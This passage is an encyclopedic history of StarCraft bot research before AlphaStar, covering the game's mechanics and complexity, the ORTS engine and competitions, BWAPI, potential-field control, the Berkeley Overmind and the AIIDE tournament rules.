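# StarCraft AI research before AlphaStar: academic work and bot competitions, 2001 to 2018

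## What a program must do to play StarCraft

StarCraft is a science-fiction strategy game for personal computers that the American company Blizzard Entertainment released in March 1998. It is a real-time strategy (RTS) game, in which players gather resources, build bases and fight simultaneously rather than in turns. An expansion, Brood War, followed later that year, and a sequel, StarCraft II, came out in 2010. Artificial intelligence researchers began using RTS games as a testbed in the early 2000s. From 2010, university groups, students and hobbyists entered bots, programs that play StarCraft by themselves, in yearly competitions. Most of this work used Brood War, and it was well under way when the London company DeepMind presented AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, in January 2019.

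### The first minutes of a game

In a standard two-player match, each player begins with one main building and four workers. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings, though most losers concede long before that.

The workers collect two resources, minerals and vespene gas. Nearly everything requires minerals, which lie on the ground in patches. Advanced units and upgrades also require gas, which a player can collect only after building an extraction plant on a geyser. Only one worker can mine a patch at a time, and each trip brings in 8 minerals, according to the fan-written StarCraft Wiki. The player must immediately choose whether to spend the first minerals on soldiers or on more workers, who will bring in more minerals.

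Before the match, each player picks one of three races. The Terrans are humans with versatile units. The Protoss are aliens whose units are strong, expensive and slow to produce. The Zerg are insect-like creatures that are cheap and individually weak, and they win by numbers. A few units are important in the history of the bots. The Zergling is a small, fast Zerg unit that fights at close range, and the Mutalisk is a Zerg flyer. The first Protoss soldiers are the Zealot, which fights with blades, and the Dragoon, a walking machine that shoots from a distance. The Carrier is a huge late-game Protoss warship that launches small fighter craft.

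Buildings unlock units and further buildings, in what players call a technology tree. To get Mutalisks, a Zerg player must build a Spawning Pool, upgrade the main building, the Hatchery, to a Lair, and then build a Spire. Players plan the opening of a game as a build order, the sequence in which they make buildings, units and upgrades. According to *Build order*, a page in the player-written encyclopedia Liquipedia, the number before each step in a written build order is how many units the player has at that moment.

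Liquipedia's *9 Pool Speed into 1 Hatch Spire (vs. Zerg)* describes an aggressive Zerg opening. With nine Drones (Zerg workers), the player turns one into a Spawning Pool, leaving eight. The player makes another Drone, then turns one into an Extractor, the Zerg gas plant. Next come an Overlord, a floating creature that raises the limit on army and worker numbers, and one more Drone. When the Extractor is ready, three Drones start gathering gas. When the Spawning Pool is ready, the player makes six Zerglings. The player spends the first 100 gas on making Zerglings faster and the next 100 on the Lair, a step toward Mutalisks.

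Under the fog of war, a player sees only what is near their own units and buildings, so each side usually sends a worker across the map early to scout. A glimpse can be enough to infer the opponent's plans from the technology tree. Dor (2024), in *StarCraft*, a scholarly book on the game, gives the example of a Terran base with no Barracks, the building that trains infantry. An experienced opponent who sees this concludes that the Barracks is hidden closer to their own base and that an attack is coming soon.

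A rush is a very early attack that gives up economic growth for surprise. It usually targets the enemy's workers. Six Zerglings that arrive before the defender has any soldiers can decide the game, so defenders often wall off the narrow entrance to their base with buildings.

Players call managing the economy, production and strategy macromanagement, or "macro", and controlling individual units in battle micromanagement, or "micro". A player must divide their actions between the two. Actions per minute (APM) measures how fast a player or bot issues commands. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, a Facebook study by Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018), cites a figure of about 350 for the best humans. The game can save a match as a replay, a record of every action from which the software can run the whole match again. Replays are useful to researchers because running one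 shows both what each player saw and what the fog hid.

### Why no strategy always wins

In StarCraft, rushing beats expanding early, expanding beats defending, and defending beats rushing. Expanding means building a second base, which takes some minutes to pay off. Until then the player has few soldiers at home, so a rush defeats this strategy. Bunkers and towers stop a rush, and the attacker has then given up economic growth without gaining anything. But towers do not threaten anybody across the map, so an opponent who expands against a purely defensive player ends up with the larger economy and then the larger army.

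*Designing Strategy*, an essay by the game designer Dor, describes this triangle and its limits. Each corner is a family of strategies, and players mix them in different proportions. A scout may reveal the opponent's choice in time to counter it, or may miss a crucial hidden building. The counters also change during a match. In Dor's example, Terran infantry in a bunker hold off the Protoss until the Dragoons get their range upgrade and can outshoot them. The Terran player then regains the advantage by researching siege mode, which lets tanks outrange the Dragoons by firing from a fixed position.

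Studies of bots give better evidence for cycles than designers' intuition does. *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (2018) describes a Zerg bot with 25 scripted build orders. If build order A usually beat B, and B usually beat C, it did not follow that A would beat C, so the bot had to be able to change its build order in mid-game. In *Rock, Paper, StarCraft*, Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues (2016) treated the choice of strategy as a game in its own right, using whole bots from a 2015 competition as the strategies. They estimated how often each bot beat each of the others from the average results of their matches, and found that some of the bots beat one another in a cycle.

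Game theory's standard solution for such a situation is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing at random and playing each option a third of the time, a strategy that can't be exploited but doesn't exploit anyone's mistakes either. Tavares and colleagues found that players did better by leaving the equilibrium against opponents who chose badly. *Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games* (Tavares, 2017) adds that a player should return to it for protection against strong opponents. The circles in these data reflect the blind spots of particular programs as much as StarCraft itself. That hardly matters to someone entering a bot competition, because those programs are the opponents.

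### Where the difficulty lies

Unlike chess players, StarCraft players act at the same time and cannot see the whole map. The game runs at 24 frames per second, so the position can change every 42 milliseconds. Orders take time to carry out. A building cannot be used until it is finished, for example, and the opponent can keep acting during construction. Whether some actions succeed depends on chance. Each player can have up to 200 units, and a program can give orders to each one individually.

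*A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that hidden information adds. A player does not know what the opponent has, though good scouting can reveal some of this. A player also does not know what the opponent will decide next. Scouting helps less with this second kind, so the player needs a model of how opponents behave.

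A program must also deal with delayed consequences. Dor recounts a tournament game from 2009–2010 in which the American professional Gregory "IdrA" Fields, while his opponent's scout was harassing his workers, misclicked and cancelled his second main building. He lost 100 minerals and some seconds of construction time, and surprised the commentators by conceding on the spot. Growth compounds, so a small early loss becomes a large one later, and an expert can judge that within moments. A program that learns from wins and losses starts without this judgement. It receives one result at the end and must work out which of thousands of earlier decisions led to it. In *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI*, Robertson and Watson (2014) give this delay as a likely reason why researchers had mostly applied reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding the outcomes of its own actions,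 to small battles and not to strategy.

### How large the game is

The figures that papers cite most often for the size of StarCraft come from the 2013 survey. For the number of possible states, Ontañón and colleagues take a map of 128 × 128 squares, which gives each unit 16,384 possible positions. With 400 units on the map, 200 for each player, the count is

16,384⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁶⁸⁵.

This calculation counts only positions, so including health, energy and current orders would raise the total. It also counts swapping two identical Zerglings as a new state. But even if all 400 units were identical, dividing by their 400! (about 10⁸⁶⁹) orderings would leave roughly 10⁸¹⁷ states, still far more than Go has.

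The branching factor, b, is the number of moves open to a player at one moment. If each unit has u possible actions and the player controls 50 to 200 units, then b lies between u⁵⁰ and u²⁰⁰, since any combination of orders is a legal move. In their survey, Ontañón and colleagues estimate u for Terran units only, assuming that at most 16 enemies are within range, that units move in eight directions, and that workers build only where they stand. A unit then has between 1 and 43 actions, typically 20 to 30. Because many actions need a pause before the unit can repeat them, they use a conservative estimate of 10, which puts b between 10⁵⁰ and 10²⁰⁰. They base the length of the game, d, on 25 minutes at 24 frames per second, which gives 25 × 60 × 24 = 36,000 decision points. The number of possible courses of play is then roughly b<sup>d</sup>.

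| | Chess | Go | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible states | about 10⁵⁰ | about 10¹⁷⁰ | at least 10¹⁶⁸⁵ |
| Moves available at one moment (b) | about 35 | 30 to 300 | 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ |
| Moves in a game (d) | about 80 | 150 to 200 | about 36,000 |
| Courses of play (b<sup>d</sup>) | about 10¹²³ | 10²²¹ to 10⁴⁹⁵ | 10 to the power of 1.8 million to 7.2 million |

These figures are all imprecise. *Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) cites the same survey but puts the branching factor at 30⁵⁰ to 30²⁰⁰, which raises the upper end by a factor of about 10⁹⁵. Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues assume 25 actions for each of 50 units and a 15-minute game, which gives 25⁵⁰ (about 10⁷⁰) moves at each of 21,600 frames. They also count 15 continuous properties per unit, in 100 steps each, and 50 that are either on or off, which makes about 10⁴⁵ states per unit. For the hundred units they assume, this gives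 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ states, although their printed formula swaps the base and exponent. *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games* (2017) still repeats the 2013 numbers, beside slightly different figures for chess and Go, and the textbook-style *Learning to Play* (2026) also gives them.

With 10⁵⁰ possible moves at every step, no program can look ahead in StarCraft as a chess program does, by directly trying moves and replies. But nearly all those moves are pointless variations on each other, and a person can play very well at 350 actions per minute, or about six commands a second. Buro and Churchill (2012), in *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, remark that complexity by itself is no convincing reason to study a game. They were interested because humans at the time beat the machines despite that complexity. They hypothesized that people reason with powerful abstractions, thinking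 of "the army" or "an attack on the second base" where a naive program sees 80 separate units.

### Dividing the problem

Bot authors mostly built such abstractions in by hand, by cutting the game into smaller problems. Ontañón and colleagues describe the usual division:

- Strategy decides what to build and which kind of army to aim for. A strategic plan typically lasts about three minutes.
- Tactics decides where groups of units go and when they fight, over about half a minute.
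- Unit control, which the survey calls reactive control, moves and aims single units from second to second: this is most of what players mean by micro.
- Terrain analysis finds the narrow passages, high ground and resource sites on the map.
- Intelligence gathering sends out scouts and keeps track of what they find.

A rush involves all of these. The strategic part of the program orders Zerglings early. The tactical part uses the terrain analysis to pick a route and try to surround the defenders, and unit control pulls a wounded Zergling out of the fight. If a scout reports a wall across the enemy's entrance, the program should reconsider the rush.

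Almost everyone split the problem into parts because this leaves far fewer options to consider. For 50 units with ten actions each, choosing jointly means 10⁵⁰ combinations, while choosing for each unit separately means looking at 500 options. But separate decisions are harder to coordinate. Fifty units that each pick their own best target may all shoot the same enemy, and the part of the program that builds new bases needs the same minerals as the part that trains soldiers. Ontañón and colleagues consider it a significant challenge in its own right to design an architecture in which such parts communicate, settle conflicts and share resources.

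### Brood War and StarCraft II for a programmer

Blizzard never published Brood War's source code or an interface for bots. According to the website *StarCraft bots*, programs reach the game through BWAPI, a library that fans made by analysing the compiled game. BWAPI lets a bot read the game and give orders. Robertson and Watson point out that researchers still could not set up an arbitrary position, skip ahead to the interesting moments, or know the exact rules behind every effect. Anyone who wanted a program to look ahead had to write a separate, simplified simulator. Blizzard and DeepMind released an official interface for StarCraft II in 2017.

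Brood War has the advantage of being more stable than StarCraft II. Dor counts 27 patches to Brood War between 1998 and 2009, most of them bug fixes or usability improvements, against 157 to StarCraft II from July 2010 to September 2019. Expansions and major patches to StarCraft II also added units, removed important ones and altered the timing of the whole game, so a bot's carefully tuned build order might stop working after the next update. Brood War bots from 2011 and 2018 could still play each other under the same rules.

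## From the 2003 call for research to the first StarCraft competition in 2010

In 2001 John Laird and Michael van Lent argued in *Human-Level AI's Killer Application* that commercial computer games were a good place to study intelligence as a whole. Most AI research then dealt with one narrow ability at a time. A game character has to plan, react and learn at once, and a simulated world costs far less than a robot. Laird and van Lent had many kinds of games in mind, from shooters to sports.

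Michael Buro, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argued for AI research on RTS games in particular. He had written Logistello, the program that beat the human world champion at the board game Othello 6–0 in 1997. He presented his argument as a conference poster in 2003 and published a longer version with his student Timothy Furtak in 2004.

### The problems Buro listed

The longer version, *RTS Games and Real-Time AI Research* by Buro and Furtak, explains why computer opponents in RTS games were still poor, even though the games had been on sale for more than ten years and a cheap computer could carry out a billion operations per second. The games are hard for programs because they have many units, hidden information and a fast pace. Game companies also put most of their effort into graphics, and left only about 15% of processor time and memory for AI. Finally, programmers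 had no way to compete with each other, unlike in chess and Othello.

Buro and Furtak named seven research problems:

- Planning against an opponent in real time. This calls for abstractions larger than "move one step north", and a way to turn the resulting plan back into orders.
- Deciding under uncertainty. Before the scouts report, a player has to act on plausible guesses about where the enemy is.
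- Modelling opponents and learning. People need only a couple of games to find an opponent's weakness, while the programs of the time kept making the same mistakes.
- Reasoning about space and time, which includes analysing the terrain.
- Managing resources, so that upgrades, for example, do not leave too little for soldiers.
- Collaborating with allies, including human ones.
- Finding paths for hundreds of units that are all moving at once.

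They illustrated the planning problem with a game of Warcraft II, an older Blizzard game. Strips of trees sealed each player into a corner of the map, with a gold mine in the centre. The human player saw that he had to cut through the trees immediately to claim the mine. The computer started chopping only when its own gold had run out. By then the human had the mine, and the computer lost to a siege. The computer needed to work out that it would run short of gold some minutes later and that clearing trees takes time, neither of which requires quick reactions.

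Buro and Furtak also had military uses in mind. They thought, far too optimistically, that there was a good chance of building a strong program within a couple of years.

### A free engine instead of a commercial game

Researchers had no easy way to connect their programs to StarCraft or Warcraft, because the companies published neither the games' network protocols nor an interface for outside programs. The games were also open to cheating. Each player's computer ran the whole match, and the software hid the enemy's units from view. This design saved network traffic because the machines only had to exchange the players' orders, but anyone who tampered with the software could see the entire map, and a tournament organiser had almost no way to check whether a bot did so.

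Buro had therefore begun his own engine, ORTS (Open Real-Time Strategy), in 2001. Only a central server held the complete game state. In each cycle it sent every player a description of what that player's units could see, waited a fixed time for commands, and carried them out in random order. It then moved the units, stopped any that collided, and worked out what each player could now see. Players' computers never received data about hidden enemy units, so a cheating program could not reveal them.

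A second article, *On the Development of a Free RTS Game Engine* by Buro and Furtak, explains that a program could send an order to every unit it controlled in each cycle, usually more than eight times a second. Units had no built-in behaviour, so to send a tank around a hill, the program had to break the route into straight segments and order each one in turn. Anyone could download and change the engine for free, and researchers could write their own games for it as scripts that set each unit's properties, such as sight range, hit points and weapons.

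This much control changes the balance of a game. In StarCraft, a tank fires automatically at enemies in range, but a player has to cast powerful spells such as Psionic Storm by hand, which limits how much damage they do. An ORTS program could cast every spell at the best moment. Buro and Furtak concluded that designers would have to account for this when setting unit costs. StarCraft's designers had set unit costs for human players, which mattered a good deal when bots began to play the game.

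### Planning by random trial

Michael Chung, a master's student of Buro and Jonathan Schaeffer at Alberta, used ORTS for one of the first attempts at the planning problem. Commercial games relied on scripts, which people had to write and test line by line, and which opponents soon learned to predict. Chung (2005), in *Monte Carlo Planning in RTS Games*, proposed borrowing a method from backgammon, bridge, poker and Scrabble programs. A Monte Carlo program plays out a random sample of possible continuations and judges its options by how they turn out on average. Chung's planner, MCPlan, worked roughly as follows:

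1. It drew up a plan at random. As *Experiments with Game Tree Search in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2012) explains, a plan was a set of destinations for the program's units.
2. It drew up random plans for the opponent too.
3. It simulated both sides carrying out their plans.
4. It scored the resulting position with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is.
5. It repeated this for many plans and followed the one that had done best. As the real game moved on, it planned again.

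This greatly reduces the number of choices, because one destination stands for a long series of small movements. Chung tested MCPlan in a capture-the-flag game on ORTS, where it did well against opponents that included one that rushed for the flag and one that stood still. But its choices were only as good as its evaluation function, which a person had to rewrite for each new game or goal.

UCT, a newer Monte Carlo method that had just made computer Go much stronger, avoids this dependence by playing every simulated battle to its end and scoring the outcome, such as the time the attackers needed or the health they had left. It records how each option has done and spends most of its simulations on the promising ones, but occasionally retries the others. By 2009 researchers had used it to plan assaults by groups of units in Wargus, a free game modelled on Warcraft II. In 12 test battles its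 plans were generally better than those of several simpler planners and of a human player, although the simulation assumed an enemy that only reacted to attacks. Neither planner managed an economy or chose an army.

### The ORTS competitions, 2006 to 2009

In 2005 Buro and three other researchers proposed a yearly tournament at a new conference, Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment (AIIDE). In *Complex Video Game AI Competitions at AIIDE’06*, Buro, Aha and colleagues complained that nobody could judge the reported results because each group tested its programs in its own way. They chose ORTS over another free engine, Stratagus, because Stratagus ran the full game on every player's machine.

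The first competition took place in June 2006 on 31 computers in a student laboratory at Alberta. It had three tasks. In one, workers had to bring in as many minerals as possible in ten minutes while avoiding obstacles and "sheep", indestructible animals that wandered at random. In another, each side had five bases with ten tanks around each, and tried to destroy the other's. The remaining task was a small RTS game with fog of war, workers, two kinds of soldiers and three kinds of buildings.

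*AI System Designs for the First RTS-Game AI Competition*, by Buro, Bergsma and colleagues, describes the entries. Alberta's tank program won 97.5% of its matches with a simple strategy. All its tanks first gathered at a point near their average position, then hunted the nearest enemies as a single group and shot the weakest first. Maastricht's program attacked in squads of five, which a group of fifty could destroy one after another. In the small RTS game, the University of Michigan's program beat Alberta's in 62% of matches, but neither program was good, and neither built a second base or any tanks.

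### An entry that steered by potential fields

Johan Hagelbäck and Stefan Johansson of the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden entered a bot in 2007 that used no route planning at all. It relied on potential fields, a technique that Ossama Khatib had introduced in 1985 to guide robots around obstacles. Every object on the map adds a number to the squares around it, positive where it attracts units and negative where it repels them. The total at a square x is

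P(x) = w₁p₁(d₁) + w₂p₂(d₂) + …,

where dᵢ is the distance from x to object i, pᵢ is the field of that object, and wᵢ is a weight that makes some fields matter more than others. A unit compares the square it stands on with the eight around it and moves to the one with the highest total.

The skill lies in choosing the fields. Hagelbäck and Johansson (2008), in *Using Multi-agent Potential Fields in Real-time Strategy Games*, wanted their tanks, which had a range of 7 squares, to shoot from as far away as possible. They gave an enemy tank this field:

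- p(d) = 2d at distances below 5 squares
- p(d) = 24.1 − d from 5 to 7 squares
- p(d) = 15 − 0.22d beyond 7 squares, up to 68

The value rises slowly as a tank approaches from far away, jumps to between 17 and 19 in a ring near maximum range, and drops again closer in. A sheep adds −10 at distances up to 1 square and −1 up to 2 squares. Suppose that a tank is 11 squares from an enemy, that a sheep stands two squares ahead of it on the direct line, and that all the weights are 1. The tank's main options are:

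| Option | From the enemy | From the sheep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 12.58 | −1 | 11.58 |
| Straight ahead | 12.80 | −10 | 2.80 |
| Diagonally ahead | 12.79 | −1 | 11.79 |
| Sideways | 12.57 | 0 | 12.57 |

The tank moves sideways. From there the best square is diagonally ahead, so the tank passes the sheep without planning a route around it. If the sheep wanders off, the numbers change and the tank goes straight on. A planned route would have to be recalculated each time something moved.

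In 2007 the bot won only 32% of its games in the tank battle, where the program from the National University of Singapore won 98%. Hagelbäck and Johansson found several faults. Tanks got stuck in dead ends, because every way out first led through lower values. They also drove into the middle of enemy groups, because the bot added the fields of all enemies together, which drew tanks to places where several enemies could shoot them. If two enemy tanks are 10 squares apart, a square halfway between them is 5 squares from each and scores 19.1 twice, or 38.2. A square on the far side of one of them, 5 squares from it and 15 from the other, scores 19.1 + 11.7 = 30.8. Hagelbäck and Johansson proposed using only the highest value that any enemy gives a square, in which case both squares score 19.1.

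The version for the full game had more fields. In *A Multi-Agent Potential Field-Based Bot for a Full RTS Game Scenario*, Hagelbäck and Johansson (2009) reversed an enemy's field while a tank reloaded, so that the tank backed out of range after each shot. Other fields attracted workers to minerals, scouts to unexplored ground and new buildings to open sites near the base. A fixed list, rather than a field, set the order of buildings and units, and a separate coordinator chose targets. For example, three tanks that each do 3 points of damage might all be able to hit enemy X, which has 8 points left, while one of them can also hit enemy Y, which has 4. If that tank shoots at Y, both enemies survive, so the coordinator has all three fire at X and destroys it.

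In 2008 Blekinge won three of the four categories. According to the ORTS (2008) competition page, its bot took 98% of the points in the tank battle and won 82.5% of its games in the full RTS game. These figures exaggerate a real improvement. The Singapore program, which had won 98% a year earlier, entered unchanged and, judging by the scores, also lost at least 82 of 100 matches to a newcomer from Argentina. Changes to the engine or the rules had probably weakened it. In the full game, Blekinge had only one opponent.

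### BWAPI opens StarCraft

ORTS had persistent trouble attracting entrants. On the 2008 page, the organizers asked for more entries in the full game, "so that we have a true competition in August", and received two. In 2009, the fan-made library BWAPI (Brood War Application Programming Interface) made it possible for researchers to use the commercial game, StarCraft.

David Churchill, who has run the AIIDE competition with Buro since 2011, explains in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* (2016) that the BWAPI library reads and writes the running game's memory. That memory stores everything in a match as numbers at particular addresses, including a Zergling's position, hit points and current order, and the player's minerals. Once the fans had worked out which addresses held what, BWAPI could fetch these numbers as the game ran and present them to a C++ program as a list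 of units and their properties. When the bot chose an order, BWAPI wrote it into memory in the format the game used for a player's commands, and Brood War carried it out as if someone had clicked a mouse.

This arrangement had the faults that Buro had built ORTS to avoid. Each computer in a Brood War match holds the complete game state in memory, including the enemy's hidden base, so BWAPI has to keep that information from the bot. Bots could also issue unlimited orders, which let them slide buildings across the map or walk ground units over walls, and the competition had to forbid such tricks.

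StarCraft displaced ORTS anyway. It had a large community of players, some of them professionals, who had spent more than a decade working out how to play it well. Bot authors could study and copy their build orders and ask experts for advice. Experts could also judge how good a bot was, whereas ORTS results only ranked a few programs against each other, and hardly anyone could say whether the winner played well. The professionals had also settled on maps that gave no race or starting position much of an advantage, while ORTS generated its terrain at random and its organisers were still adjusting the strength of units from one year to the next. Buro and Furtak themselves had hoped in 2004 to learn from human experts, and had noted the tournaments with considerable prize money taking place all over the world, which used commercial games.

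Alberta held the last ORTS competition in 2009. Its researchers started writing a StarCraft bot in the summer of 2010.

### Four tournaments and two laptops

Ben Weber of the University of California, Santa Cruz, organised the first StarCraft competition for the AIIDE conference in 2010. Like the ORTS events, it divided the game into tasks of increasing difficulty:

| Tournament | Task | Winner | Runner-up |
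|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Battles between given groups of units on flat ground | FreSCBot | Sherbrooke |
| 2 | Small battles on more complex terrain | FreSCBot | Sherbrooke |
| 3 | Protoss only, no advanced units, one known map, no fog of war | MimicBot | Botnik |
| 4 | The complete game | Overmind | Krasi0 |

*StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010), published by Weber's research group, the Expressive Intelligence Studio, describes the winners. FreSCBot controlled its units with finite-state machines. Each unit is in one of a few states, such as attacking or retreating, and fixed rules determine when it changes to another. MimicBot took advantage of the missing fog of war by copying its opponent's build order. Copying would have been much harder in the complete game, where a bot sees little of the enemy's base. MimicBot also gained a small economic advantage where it could, and built its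 own gas plant on the opponent's geyser.

The main event imitated a professional tournament. Bots could play any race, on five well-known professional maps that Weber had announced in advance. Each match was best of five games, and a bot left the tournament after losing two matches. The organisers ran every game by hand on two laptops, starting StarCraft on both, creating and joining the game, watching it and writing down the result. The bots could not store anything between matches, so they could not learn about their opponents from one match to the next.

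Sources disagree on how many took part. Churchill counts 26 entrants across the four tournaments. EIS mentions 28 teams, and *StarCraft AI Competition Results*, Weber's notice on the technology site Slashdot (bgweber, 2010), gives 28 submissions. The most likely explanation is that two of the submitted bots never played. A later journal figure of 17 seems to count only the main event. The smaller tournaments had six, two and eight competitors, which would bring the total to 33 entries. That fits the counts of 26 and 28 if several teams entered more than one tournament, as those behind FreSCBot and Sherbrooke did.

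Churchill puts the number of games in the elimination tournament at about 60, which is too few for 17 bots. Sixteen of them had to lose two matches each, so there were at least 32 matches, or 96 games if every match lasted at least three games, as the rules suggest. Either some matches were shorter or one of the numbers is wrong. Either way, the bots played very few games, so a bot could advance far through a lucky draw. Churchill reports that some participants complained about this.

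Krasi0, a Terran bot by the Bulgarian programmer Krasimir Krastev, reached the final by playing defensively. It built bunkers, missile turrets and siege tanks until it had a certain number of units, then sent an army of mechanical units to besiege the enemy's base. It lost only to Overmind, which won the tournament. A former World Cyber Games competitor still beat the best bots in an exhibition at the conference.

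Another event that year, at the IEEE conference on Computational Intelligence and Games (CIG), had no winner. Weber organised it with Mike Preuss and Johan Hagelbäck, who wrote the Blekinge bot. They planned a restricted game like the one in Weber's third tournament, with Terrans in place of Protoss, and made their own maps for it. Many of the bots used a library called BWTA to analyse the terrain, and it crashed so often on these maps that the organisers could not announce a result. CIG used standard maps made for human players the following year.

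### The Berkeley Overmind

A large team at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote Overmind, named after the ruler of the Zerg in StarCraft's story. It played Zerg, and its strategy relied on one type of unit, the Mutalisk. Mutalisks are fast and can fly over cliffs and walls, so they can attack a base from any side and leave before the defenders arrive.

In a typical game, as Churchill describes it, Overmind began with Zerglings and Sunken Colonies, which are defensive structures, to protect its second base while it saved for its first Mutalisks. The Mutalisks flew to the enemy's base and circled its edge. If they did not win immediately, they picked off undefended targets, weakening the enemy while Overmind's economy grew. Once Overmind was far enough ahead, it finished the game with a large attack. EIS adds that Overmind scouted its opponents well and disrupted their economies.

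Overmind steered its Mutalisks with potential fields, the same technique Blekinge used. The technique suits Mutalisks better than tanks because cliffs and dead ends, which had trapped Blekinge's units, do not stop flyers. If missile turrets repel Mutalisks and exposed workers attract them, a flock will follow the edge of the defences until it reaches a gap, without an explicit plan. This is close to the behaviour Churchill describes.

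Overmind also controlled Mutalisks differently from human players, who stack them so that the enemy cannot pick out and kill the damaged ones. According to EIS, the Berkeley team noticed that some Mutalisks in a tight stack do not fire. Overmind therefore kept each Mutalisk constantly moving while getting as much damage from it as possible. A team member who wrote most of this code explained in the discussion under bgweber's notice that people clump Mutalisks mainly because they cannot give each one a separate order every second. For a dozen Mutalisks, that would take 720 actions a minute, about twice the rate of the best humans. Overmind spread its Mutalisks out against Corsairs and Valkyries, whose weapons hit several flyers at once.

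So part of Overmind's strength came from speed that no person could match, in a game whose designers had assumed human limits. Its judgement was less impressive. Another commenter noticed that in one video the Mutalisks attacked siege tanks, which cannot shoot at flyers, before the Goliaths that could shoot back.

People supplied most of the strategic knowledge. Oriol Vinyals, who later led DeepMind's work on StarCraft II, was a doctoral student at Berkeley and had played StarCraft intensely. According to *Checking in with the DeepMind StarCraft II Team* (Groot, 2018), an interview for Blizzard, a friend asked Vinyals to look at the project. He started playing against the bot, and the team named him its "coach". Vinyals describes the approach as a system of rules based on expert knowledge, with the decision to build many Mutalisks made in advance.

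Alberta's first bot, UAlbertaBot, also played Zerg and relied on Mutalisks in 2010. Churchill, who led its development, thought its fighting was well implemented, but the bot had serious errors in its early game and build-order planning. Krasi0 knocked it out in the third round.

Overmind had a weakness in the early game too, though its opponents in 2010 failed to exploit it. Until the first Mutalisks hatched, it had only Zerglings and Sunken Colonies while it was spending on a second base. The team told the organisers of the 2011 competition that rushes by any of the three races beat it easily. The new rules also required every team to let the organisers publish its source code, which the Berkeley team did not want. Overmind did not return, and Berkeley undergraduates entered a Terran bot called Undermind in its place.

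## The three annual competitions, 2011 to 2018

From 2011 to 2018, bot authors could enter three StarCraft competitions a year. The AIIDE and CIG competitions each belonged to an academic conference, and their organisers ran as many games as possible at top speed, without an audience. The Student StarCraft AI Tournament (SSCAIT) ran online all year and streamed its games live, one at a time. In all three, two bots played the complete game of Brood War under the fog of war. Many bots entered more than one competition, and a bot's results can differ between them because the rules differed.

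### AIIDE replaces elimination with a round robin

When Churchill and Buro moved the AIIDE competition to the University of Alberta in 2011, they dropped the three smaller tournaments, which had attracted few entries. After the complaints about lucky draws, they also replaced elimination with a round robin, in which every bot plays every other equally often and the bot with the highest win percentage takes first place. The 13 bots of 2011 formed 78 pairs, and each pair played 30 games. The 2,340 games took five days on the computers of a student laboratory.

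The organisers' *Revised Rules* of 2011 gave a bot 42 milliseconds to respond to each frame. A bot lost if it took more than 10 seconds on two frames, more than one second on ten, or more than 55 milliseconds on 200. If neither side had won after an hour, StarCraft's built-in score decided the game.

The ten maps came from professional tournaments, and bot authors could download them months in advance. Churchill and Buro wanted authors to prepare for known maps and likely opponents, as human professionals do. AIIDE results therefore partly reflected how well authors had prepared.

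Authors also had to let the organisers publish their source code, the condition that Overmind's team had declined. In *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* (2018), Čertický, Churchill and colleagues give three reasons for the rule:

- Writing a bot took a great deal of time, and newcomers could save much of it by starting from an existing one.
- Nobody could watch thousands of games for signs of cheating, but the organisers could look for it in the code.
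- Authors could borrow each other's techniques. Ideally, every new bot would then be at least as strong as those of the year before.

Opinions on the rule had varied. Authors kept their copyright. The organisers advised anyone with unpublished ideas in their code to file a technical report first, and reserved the right to reject code deliberately made unreadable, for example with misleading variable names.

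Churchill and Buro had a conflict of interest because they entered UAlbertaBot and received everyone else's code before the tournament. They therefore sent the other teams a checksum of their own files, a short code computed from the files' contents, before accepting any entries. The other teams could then have detected any later change to UAlbertaBot. A random number generator picked the maps for each pairing, and its starting value combined numbers that all the teams sent in.

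Until 2014 the competition had to fit between two university terms, when students were not using the laboratory. In 2015 the organisers moved it to 12 virtual machines on four servers, so it could run for two weeks.

### How the Tournament Manager runs a game

A round robin needs far more games than anyone can start by hand. In the summer of 2011, Churchill and an undergraduate, Jason Lorenz, wrote the Tournament Manager to run them automatically. One computer, the server, stores the bots, the maps and the list of games to play. The other computers, the clients, run StarCraft, and each game needs two of them. AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition's *Tournament Manager Software* describes the process:

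1. Every two seconds, the server checks whether two clients are free. It waits if another pair is still setting up a game, because with two games open for joining on the same network, a bot might join the wrong one.
2. The server sends the clients the bots and the map, and tells one client to host the game and the other to join it.
3. Each client closes any copy of StarCraft that is still running, records which programs are open, and starts the game.
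4. A module inside StarCraft writes the state of the game to a file every few frames. The client checks this file for crashes, frozen games and bots that have used too much time, and reports to the server once a second.
5. When the game ends, the clients send the server the result, the replay and any files that the bots have saved.
6. Each client closes all programs that were not open at the start, deletes leftover files and reports that it is free.

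The last step keeps a crashed bot from running on in the background, where it could slow down the bots in the next game. If the organisers have to stop the server, it can later resume the competition and replay any unfinished games.

In 2011 the organisers deleted the bots' saved files between rounds. They had planned to let bots keep records of their opponents, but the software started games whenever computers became free, so at a given moment one bot might have played more games than another and had more to learn from.

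They solved this in 2012 by giving each bot two folders, one to read from and one to write to. The server copies the contents of the write folder into the read folder only after every pair of bots has played once on the current map, so during a round bots can use only what they learned in earlier rounds. A later version of the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition's *Tournament Rules* warns authors that a new file replaces an old one of the same name. To keep a running record, a bot has to read its old totals, add the latest result and save the new totals.

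Because some bots learned during the tournament, its length could affect who won. In 2017 Iron, a bot that did not learn, led for most of the competition. Its win rate slowly fell while the win rates of two bots that did learn, ZZZKBot and PurpleWave, rose. They overtook Iron around round 85 of 110, so Iron would have won if the competition had ended after 80 rounds.

### CIG experiments with the rules

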